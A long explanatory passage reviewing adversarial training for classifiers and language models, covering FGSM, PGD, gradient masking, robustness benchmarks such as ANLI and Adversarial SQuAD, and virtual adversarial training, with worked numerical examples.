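# Adversarial training for language models: perturbed embeddings, virtual adversarial training and the balance between accuracy and robustness

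## Background: losses, gradients, embeddings and two kinds of accuracy

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered to raise its error as much as possible, with each alteration kept within a small, fixed limit. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers between 2013 and 2018 and began adapting it to text in 2016. Since 2024 they have also used it to make chat models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get harmful answers from a model trained to refuse.

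Adversarial training addresses failures like this one, from a standard collection of film reviews. A classifier, a model that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, correctly labelled this review negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, then changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the same classifier labelled it positive. Across the collection, such swaps cut that classifier's accuracy from 80.7 to 3.1 percent. The accuracy of BERT, a much stronger language model that Google released in 2018, fell from 86.0 to 11.5 percent.

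Adversarial training looks for the most damaging of these alterations during training, then adjusts the model to give the right answer despite it. Jin and colleagues applied this directly to the text. They added reviews that had fooled BERT to its training data, kept the original labels, retrained the model and attacked it again. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 18.7 percent, and the search for word swaps is slow, averaging 166 queries to BERT for each short review. Most work on language models instead leaves the words alone and shifts the numbers that represent them inside the model, because a little calculus then gives the most damaging direction almost at once.

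### Losses and their two gradients

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a film-review classifier with six features, including the number of positive words in the review (3), the number of negative words (2) and the logarithm of its length. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds everything up to get 0.833, and converts that sum into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, so it is zero when that probability is 1. In this example, the loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative.

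The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary training takes the gradient with respect to the parameters θ (here the weights and a constant term) and steps the opposite way. Jurafsky and Martin start a two-feature version of the classifier with every parameter at zero, so for a positive review it gives the correct label a probability of 0.50. The gradient is (−1.5, −1.0, −0.5). Subtracting one tenth of it moves the parameters to (0.15, 0.10, 0.05) and raises the probability of the correct label to 0.67.

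An attacker uses the same loss but holds θ fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input x, as the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explain. For the six-feature classifier and a positive review, this gradient is −0.30 times the weights. Its largest component is for the count of negative words, which has a weight of −5.0, so increasing that count raises the loss fastest. Swapping one neutral word for a negative one lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.70 to below 0.02.

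### Norms and budgets

The perturbation δ that an attacker adds to x needs a limit, since otherwise the attacker could replace the input with a different one. The limit, or budget, is a number ε that the size of δ may not exceed. Size can be measured by the L2 norm, which is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squares), or by the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the L2 norm is 0.5 and the L∞ norm is 0.4. In two dimensions, the points within an L2 budget form a disc around x, and those within an L∞ budget form a square.

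The choice of norm can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the six features of the review classifier could vary continuously and the attacker had an L∞ budget of 0.1. The worst perturbation moves every feature by the full 0.1 in the direction that lowers the classifier's sum. The sum then falls by 0.1 times the total absolute size of the weights, or 1.19, and the probability of "positive" drops from 0.70 to 0.41, which changes the prediction to negative. An L2 budget of 0.1 lowers the sum by only 0.61, and the prediction stays positive. The gap between the two norms widens with dimension. Moving each of 768 coordinates by 0.1 produces a vector of L2 length 2.8, so L∞ and L2 budgets with the same numerical value can allow perturbations of very different sizes.

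Mądry and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why models with many inputs are so easy to fool. Many tiny shifts in the right direction add up to a large one, while random shifts mostly cancel. In the image experiments they describe, random noise seldom changed a classifier's answer, but steps in a calculated direction often did. One of the main questions about the method is how far this difference carries over to language models.

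### Tokens and embeddings

A word cannot change by a small amount, just as a count of negative words cannot go up by 0.1. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest encoding of a token is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. Changing the token moves the 1 to another place, with no intermediate steps. The model therefore looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of real numbers that it learns in training (768 of them in the smaller standard version of BERT). If "good" had the embedding (0.8, 0.1) and "fine" had (0.7, 0.3), the model could also compute with (0.78, 0.13), and the loss would have a gradient there too.

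A perturbed embedding such as (0.78, 0.13) matches no word, so nobody can type it as input. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) brought the technique to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Because of this mismatch, and because an outside adversary presumably has no access to the embedding layer, they proposed the method only as a regulariser, a constraint during training that helps a model do better on new data. Later authors have often hoped it would also make models robust to attack.

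### Comparing two predictions, and training in two stages

Cross-entropy needs a true label. A related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

KL[p ‖ q] = Σₖ p(k) log( p(k) / q(k) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the cross-entropy of q against p, minus the part due to p's own uncertainty, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Take p to be the review classifier's original prediction (0.70 positive, 0.30 negative) and q its prediction after the L∞ attack (0.41 and 0.59). The divergence is about 0.17, and calculating it doesn't require knowing whether the review was in fact positive. Miyato and colleagues used this to train on unlabelled text, penalising the model when a small perturbation changed its prediction. This method is called virtual adversarial training.

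Modern language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a large body of raw text. BERT does this by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. In fine-tuning, the model continues training on a much smaller labelled set for one particular task, such as sorting reviews. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) pre-trained BERT on 13 gigabytes of Wikipedia for a million steps, and some of the tasks they then fine-tuned it for have fewer than 4,000 training examples. Adversarial training can be used at either stage, but it adds a search for δ to every step, so it adds far less computation in fine-tuning.

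### Clean accuracy and the GLUE tasks

Generalisation is performance on unseen data of the ordinary kind, and the usual measure of it is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test examples that a model gets right. For language models of this period the standard yardstick was GLUE, for which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, gathered nine English tasks. Four of them come up again and again in work on adversarial training:

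| Task | Question put to the model | Training examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical English? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| MNLI | Does a premise entail a hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | Accuracy |

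F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with zero for uninformed guessing. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a large dataset drawn from ten genres of written and spoken English so that researchers could test a model on genres absent from its training data.

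A regulariser has the most room to help on the small tasks, but chance is also most likely to mislead researchers there. Liu and colleagues list 276 examples in the RTE development set, on which researchers usually compare methods, so a gain of one percentage point is fewer than three sentence pairs. GLUE also became outdated quickly, and BERT's arrival soon made it necessary to extend it to a harder suite, SuperGLUE. GLUE scores are now useful for comparing training methods on the models of 2018 to 2020, but they are of little use for judging current systems.

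### Three meanings of robustness

Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy when an adversary may alter each input before the model receives it. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) defines it as the model's average score over the test set after every example has passed through the adversary. The figure is meaningless unless one knows which adversary was used. Papers on language models use "robustness" for at least three different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

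**Robustness in the embedding space** means that the loss rises little under any perturbation of the embeddings within a budget ε. Adversarial training on embeddings optimizes for this directly, so it very likely produces some of it. Measuring it requires access to the model's internals.

**Robustness to token-level attacks** means accuracy when the attacker changes the actual text. The standard example is TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the model's prediction depends on it, then works through the words from most to least influential. For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, drops those that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much by an automatic measure, and tries the rest. If one flips the label, the attack ends. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the most damaging substitute and moves to the next word.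 Most of the attack's effect comes from choosing which words to change. When the same share of words was changed but the words were picked at random, BERT kept 68.3 percent accuracy on the film reviews, compared with 11.5 percent under the full attack.

A swap only counts if a human reader would still give the text its original label. In examples from *Breaking BERT* (2025), changing "expensive" to "cheap" fails because it changes the sentiment, while changing "little" to "petite" passes. TextFooler's swaps do not always meet this standard. When Jin and colleagues asked people to classify original and altered texts, the labels agreed for 92 percent of film reviews and 85 percent of sentence pairs. Some of the measured drop in accuracy therefore comes from texts whose meaning changed, but far too little to explain a fall to 11.5 percent.

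**Robustness to hard examples written by people** is mainly tested with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which uses the same three-way classification task as MNLI. These examples are not small perturbations of existing ones. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave paid writers a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a model would misclassify. Given a passage that defined melee weapons by contrast with ranged ones, one writer wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which the model labelled an entailment although it contradicts the passage. Other people checked the label of every example that fooled the model. The process ran for three rounds, and each later round used a stronger model trained on examples from the earlier rounds.

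A BERT model with 86.7 percent accuracy on MNLI scores zero on ANLI's first round because the test set consists of examples that this same model got wrong. Its 29 percent on the later rounds, where guessing would give 33, is better evidence of a general weakness, since people wrote those examples to fool RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT. Datasets built to fool current models can still become easy for later ones. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the example of SWAG, which was built this way and which BERT more or less solved soon after the dataset appeared.

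Adversarial SQuAD is slightly different because people only edited its examples. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to each paragraph. The sentence resembles the question but doesn't change the correct answer. A set of rules drafted these sentences, and crowdworkers corrected them. For example, one paragraph says that John Elway won the Super Bowl at 38. When Jia and Liang added a sentence about "Quarterback Jeff Dean" and an invented "Champ Bowl", a leading model gave Dean as the answer. The average F1 score of sixteen models, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75 to 36. Human scores fell by about 3 points when the added sentence was chosen at random from those the crowdworkers had approved.

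Jia and Liang point out that this failure is the opposite of the one familiar from images. An image classifier is too sensitive if invisible noise changes its answer. A reading system that mistakes a sentence about Jeff Dean for one about John Elway is too stable, because it does not respond to a change in meaning. Training on perturbed embeddings teaches a model to keep the same answer under small shifts, which addresses oversensitivity. There is no obvious reason for it to cure overstability, so if it does, that needs a separate explanation.

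Authors do not always distinguish between these properties. Liu and colleagues introduce the problem by citing TextFooler, an attack that had cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6 to 6.8 percent. They then measure robustness on ANLI, Adversarial SQuAD and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Improvement on those three is useful, but it does not show whether the model would still misclassify text after word substitutions such as "engineered circumstances".

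## Adversarial training in image classification, 2013 to 2018

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, and researchers first studied such changes in images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce it:

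minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = the chosen wrong label

Here f(x) is the label that the network assigns to x, and every pixel of x + δ must stay within its valid range. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical method, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of δ and the loss for the wrong label. They adjusted the weighting to make δ as small as they could. They found such a perturbation for every image they tried on every network they studied, and they called the altered images, which were hard to tell from the originals, adversarial examples. The image classifier AlexNet labelled every image in one set of them an ostrich.

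Random noise did far less damage than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (where a pixel runs from 0 to 1) made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51 percent correctly. Adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The perturbations also worked across networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained similar networks on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations computed for one network and scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1 caused a 43 percent error rate on the other, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise of the same size.

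They also tried continually mixing new adversarial examples into the training data. A small network reached a test error below 1.2 percent on unaltered digits, compared with about 1.3 percent for dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training. The error fell only when they perturbed the outputs of every layer as well as the images, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. But each adversarial example needed its own numerical search, so the method required too much computation for wider use.

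### Linearity and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the reals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that networks behave too much like linear functions of very many inputs.

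As with the review classifier, the worst L∞ perturbation changes a linear score w·x by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For n inputs with an average absolute weight of m, this change is εmn, which grows in proportion to n. The typical effect of shifts with random signs grows only with the square root of n. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the weights are equal in size, the worst perturbation changes the score 28 times as much as a typical random one with the same ε.

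Neural networks are not linear overall, but their designers favour nearly linear components because those are easier to train. If the loss is close to linear near x, a first-order approximation should be enough to find a damaging perturbation. Write ℓ(θ, x, y) for the loss and g for its gradient with respect to x. Then

ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(θ, x, y) + g·δ

Only g·δ depends on the perturbation, and it is a sum of products gᵢδᵢ, one for each coordinate. With each δᵢ confined between −ε and ε, a product is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. The best perturbation is therefore

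δ = ε sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient. The L2 version is δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, because a vector of fixed length has the largest dot product with g when it points in the same direction.

### A worked example

Suppose a logistic classifier has weights (3, 4) and no bias, and the input (0.2, 0.1) has a positive label. The score is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.0. The probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), or 0.73, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), or 0.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −0.27 times the weights, so the attacker can increase the loss by moving the input in the direction opposite to the weights.

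| Budget | Worst perturbation | Score | Loss | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.73 |
| L2, ε = 0.1 | (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.62 |
| L∞, ε = 0.1 | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.57 |

With the L2 budget, the attacker moves the input 0.1 directly opposite the weight vector, which has length 5, and lowers the score by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. With the L∞ budget, the score falls by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. FGSM finds the exact worst point here because the score is linear and the loss always rises as the score falls.

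In this case adversarial training has a closed form. For a positive example, training against the L∞ attack means minimising log(1 + exp(−(w·x − ε‖w‖₁))). This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to the loss, but here the penalty is subtracted from the score inside the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that its effect can therefore fade once the classifier is confident enough, whereas ordinary weight decay keeps penalising the weights.

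### What training on one-step attacks achieved

For a deep network, FGSM is only an approximation, but it worked well as an attack. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, to 89.4 percent. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 percent.

They then trained such networks on the average of two losses, one on the original image and one on its FGSM version, recomputing the perturbation as the parameters changed. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94 to 0.84 percent for the original network and from 1.14 to an average of 0.782 percent for a larger one.

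Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether random perturbations would work as well as adversarial ones. They trained one network with each pixel shifted by +ε or −ε at random, and another with shifts drawn uniformly from the range between −ε and +ε. On FGSM examples, the networks still had error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 percent. The adversarial direction was therefore essential for resistance to attack on images. The experiment is weaker evidence about accuracy on unaltered inputs, because the error rates reported for the noise-trained networks are for FGSM examples.

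"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reported different results from Szegedy and colleagues on where to apply the perturbation. When hidden layers with no upper limit on their outputs were perturbed, training made those outputs so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. The paper concluded that perturbing the input was usually better. The same problem can arise for any learned representation, including word embeddings.

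### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation for each example, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on those worst cases. This min-max objective has the advantage of not referring to any particular attack. If the inner maximum is small for an example, no perturbation within the budget can produce a large loss on it.

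FGSM solves the inner problem in one step, on the assumption that the loss is linear across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. (The name comes from minimisation; here the steps go uphill.) For an L∞ budget, each step is

δ ← Π[ δ + η sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)) ]

where η is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns δ to the nearest point within the budget. For L∞, this means clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε, so with ε = 0.1 the vector (−0.12, −0.05) becomes (−0.1, −0.05). For L2, it means shortening a vector that has become too long, so (−0.12, −0.16), with length 0.2, becomes (−0.06, −0.08). One training step then runs as follows:

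1. Choose a random starting δ within the budget.
2. Repeat the PGD step K times with θ fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ, treating δ as a constant, and update θ.

The loss surface of a neural network has many local peaks, so PGD could easily stop at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they could not exclude a rare, much higher peak that all the searches had missed. In training they used a single random start for each example, because the example gets a new one each time it is reused.

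### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Step 3 is meant to reduce the worst-case loss φ(θ) = max over δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y). It needs justification because it treats δ as fixed, even though the worst δ changes when θ changes.

Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, covers this case. Suppose that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of ℓ with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ. If there is a single worst perturbation δ*, then

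∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in θ shifts δ*, but because δ* already maximizes the loss, the shift doesn't change the loss to first order. In the logistic example, the worst input under the L∞ attack is (0.1, 0), where the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights is (−0.043, 0). Differentiating the closed form, which includes the attacker's response, gives the same gradient. On the clean input the gradient is (−0.054, −0.027), so ordinary training would increase both weights. Adversarial training increases only the first, because the attacker can reduce the second feature to zero.

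Real networks violate the theorem's conditions in several ways. For example, many use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. The loss has no gradient where a unit's input is exactly zero, but Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because training almost never lands on such a point.

A more serious difficulty is that PGD finds a local maximum of the loss and may miss the global one. Mądry and colleagues answered that the theorem still applies to a smaller region where that local maximum is the highest point. The update therefore at least lowers the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found, though it might not lower the loss elsewhere within the budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to the inner problem can make the gradient for θ misleading.

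Ties between worst perturbations cause another problem. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, even if several maximisers tie. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. Cevher, one of the group, gives a small counterexample in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let θ be a single number, let δ range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be θδ. The worst-case loss is then |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ ties. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update moves θ below 0, which raises |θ| however small the step. Mądry and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink like this one it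 can rise in both directions.

Ties may matter in practice, since Cevher reports that attacks from different starting points usually end at clearly different perturbations with similarly high losses. These are only near ties, but a training step of ordinary size could reduce the loss at one perturbation and increase it at another. Latorre and colleagues devised a corrected update that made robustness rise faster early in training. However, ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling a layer's outputs, and they could not explain why. The case for PGD training therefore rests mainly on experiments, such as those by Mądry and colleagues, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

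### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples generated with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. Its accuracy was 98.8 percent on clean images, 93.2 percent against a 40-step attack, and 89.3 percent against the strongest attack they tried, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts. With ordinary training, the same network had 99.2 percent accuracy on clean images and 6.4 percent under FGSM.

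CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was much harder. Here the budget was 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, about a tenth of the MNIST budget, and training used seven steps of size 2. These are the accuracies of their larger network, in percent, after three kinds of training:

| Training | Clean | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
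| On FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

PGD training raised robust accuracy from 3.5 to 45.8 percent but somewhat lowered clean accuracy. Robustness also depended on network size. A smaller version of the network reached 43.7 percent, and on MNIST the smallest networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label.

The MNIST figure is a poor guide to other data because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes almost any perturbation smaller than 0.5, which doesn't work for photographs. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust network had turned into a few filters that did something similar to rounding, passing on only pixels above a threshold.

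### Gradient masking

The model in the middle row of the CIFAR-10 table appears robust only if FGSM is the sole test. Its accuracy under FGSM is 95.1 percent, higher than on clean images, but an attack that takes twenty smaller steps within the same perturbation budget reduces it to zero.

Part of the explanation is label leaking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) identified in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label by a simple, predictable rule, so a network can learn to recognise the resulting pattern and infer the label from it. Accuracy can therefore be higher with the perturbation than without it.

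Label leaking does not fully explain the failure, because Kurakin and colleagues found a similar one with a one-step attack that does not use the true label. This attack pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. After training on it, their network had about 74 percent accuracy against it at every budget they tested. Against an iterated version of the attack, accuracy was 29.1 percent with a budget of 2 (out of 255) and 1.5 percent with a budget of 16, hardly better than without adversarial training.

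Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this happens. A one-step attack is only as good as its linear approximation of the loss, which depends on the parameters that training is adjusting. Training can reduce the loss on one-step examples by making the loss low throughout the budget, as intended, or by making it curve sharply around each data point, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction. In the second case, known as gradient masking, the damaging perturbations still exist, but the one-step attack no longer finds them.

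Tramèr and colleagues tested Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network for gradient masking. The one-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6 percent. When they took a small random step before computing the gradient, keeping the total perturbation budget the same, the error rate rose to 64.8 percent. Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3 percent errors, more than those computed on the target itself, although an attacker with full access to the target ought to do better. The target's gradients were on average larger than those of an ordinary network, but they pointed in the wrong direction for an attack.

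The change can be sudden. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a network as it trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 percent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. At the same time, gradients at nearby points became misaligned, so the loss was no longer locally linear. Training on FGSM had eventually destroyed the near-linearity that FGSM depends on and that Goodfellow and colleagues had used to explain adversarial examples.

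Adding a random start before the single step delays the collapse but does not prevent it. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter used a random start to raise accuracy under PGD from zero to 44 percent at a budget of 8. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a version with a slightly longer step still collapsed to zero at a budget of 10. PGD training is less vulnerable because the attack recomputes the gradient at several points away from the original image, so curving the loss surface around that image is not enough to defeat the attack.

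Misleading gradients also undermined defences unrelated to FGSM training. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened predictions of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced stronger attacks that succeeded every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. One of the two exceptions was the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy of 47 percent under attack was close to what they had reported.

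Athalye and colleagues list four signs that a claim of robustness may rest on gradient masking: one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, attacks transferred from another model do better than direct ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss, or a larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful. Passing these checks does not prove robustness. Accuracy under a given attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find more adversarial examples. PGD training became the standard because its results, unlike those of most rivals, held up under serious attack.

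### The cost of PGD training

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. PGD training with K attack steps takes K + 1 such pairs, one for each attack step and one to update θ, so it needs K + 1 times as much computation. FGSM training needs twice as much computation as ordinary training, PGD with the seven steps used on CIFAR-10 needs eight times as much, and PGD with the forty steps used on MNIST needs 41 times as much. The trained network runs at its usual speed.

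*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that the seven-step CIFAR-10 training took about four days on one graphics processor. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes PGD training on ImageNet spread over 53 machines. The amount of computation required soon led researchers to look for versions that needed less, and it was a serious obstacle to using the method on large language models.

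## Virtual adversarial training: smoothness without labels, 2015 to 2018

FGSM and PGD both increase the loss against the true label, so they work only on labelled data. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) removed that restriction. Its attack looks for the small perturbation that most changes the model's current prediction, whether or not that prediction is right, and training then penalises the change. Labels are usually expensive and raw images or text are not, so the method could train on far more data. The main aim was better accuracy on new inputs, with resistance to attack as a secondary benefit. A longer paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), added most of the comparisons with random noise.

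### Replacing the label with a prediction

Cross-entropy is the KL divergence between a one-hot distribution, which puts probability 1 on the true label, and the model's prediction. Ordinary adversarial training therefore looks for the δ that moves the prediction at x + δ as far as possible from the one-hot distribution.

Ideally the comparison would be with the true probabilities of the labels given x, but nobody knows those, and the one-hot label is only a stand-in. Miyato and colleagues chose a different stand-in, the model's prediction at x under its current parameters, written θ̂. They called this a virtual label, and argued that it should be close to the truth once the model has learned from enough labelled examples. The full objective of virtual adversarial training (VAT) is

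min over θ of E_labelled[ ℓ(θ, x, y) ] + α E_all[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of KL[ p(·|x, θ̂) ‖ p(·|x + δ, θ) ] ]

The first average is over the labelled examples, and the second is over all examples, labelled or not. The second average is the smoothness term, which is multiplied by the smoothness weight α. In 2015 the group defined local distributional smoothness as the negative of the inner maximum, so a smoother model scored higher. In 2017 they dropped the minus sign but kept the name.

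Here is how this differs from the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues:

| | Min-max objective | VAT |
|---|---|---|
| What δ maximises | Loss against the true label | Divergence from the prediction at x |
| Data used in the search for δ | Labelled | Labelled and unlabelled |
| Loss on unaltered inputs | No separate term | Kept as the first term |
| Settings | ε | ε and α |
| A value of zero in the inner maximum | Certain, correct predictions throughout the budget | The same prediction throughout the budget, right or wrong |

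The last row matters most because only the labelled loss pushes the model towards correct answers. A model that gave the same answer to every input would have a perfect smoothness term and be useless. Untrained networks come close to this. In the 2015 experiments, the term was almost zero at the start because the networks predicted nearly equal probabilities for all classes on every input.

Unlabelled data helps by revealing clusters that the decision boundary should avoid. Miyato and colleagues illustrated this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in two dimensions. Early in training, the boundary cut through clusters, and the smoothness term was large there because a small step across the boundary changed the prediction. Reducing the term pushed the boundary into the gaps between clusters, and the model gave unlabelled points the same label as the labelled points near them. The method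 therefore relies on classes forming clusters with gaps between them.

### Finding the worst direction

FGSM approximates the loss by a straight line and follows its slope. That fails here. Write D(δ) for the divergence between the predictions at x and x + δ, with the parameters held at θ̂. D is zero at δ = 0 and can never be negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The first useful term in the expansion is the second-order one:

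D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at δ = 0, and it describes how sharply D curves upwards in each direction. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which H stretches it. For an input with d coordinates there are d such directions at right angles to one another. If δ has components c₁, …, c_d along them, then

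δᵀHδ = λ₁c₁² + … + λ_d c_d²

D has a minimum at zero, so no eigenvalue is negative. The squared components add up to at most ε², so the total is largest when the perturbation has length ε and points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. This worst perturbation causes a divergence of about ½ε²λ₁.

Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016), in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*, identified H as a Fisher information matrix, a standard statistical measure of how strongly a distribution responds to a change in some quantity, in this case the input:

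H = Σₖ p(k) gₖgₖᵀ

where gₖ is the gradient of log p(k) with respect to x. Each class contributes one direction to this sum, so the number of non-zero eigenvalues is at most the number of classes, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the limit is in fact one lower. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, yet to this order of approximation a ten-class model responds to movement in at most nine directions.

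Computing H is impractical because it has d² entries, and the time to find its eigenvectors grows as d³. Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, without computing the others. It starts from a random unit vector v, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component along the leading eigenvector outgrows the rest. The method fails only if v starts exactly perpendicular to the leading eigenvector.

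Even the product Hv does not require H. It is the rate at which the gradient of D changes as δ moves along v, so the difference between two nearby gradients approximates it:

Hv ≈ [ ∇D(ξv) − ∇D(0) ] / ξ = ∇D(ξv) / ξ

Here ξ is a tiny number (10⁻⁶ in the 2017 experiments), and the second gradient drops out because it is zero. Rescaling to length one also cancels the division by ξ. One training step then runs as follows:

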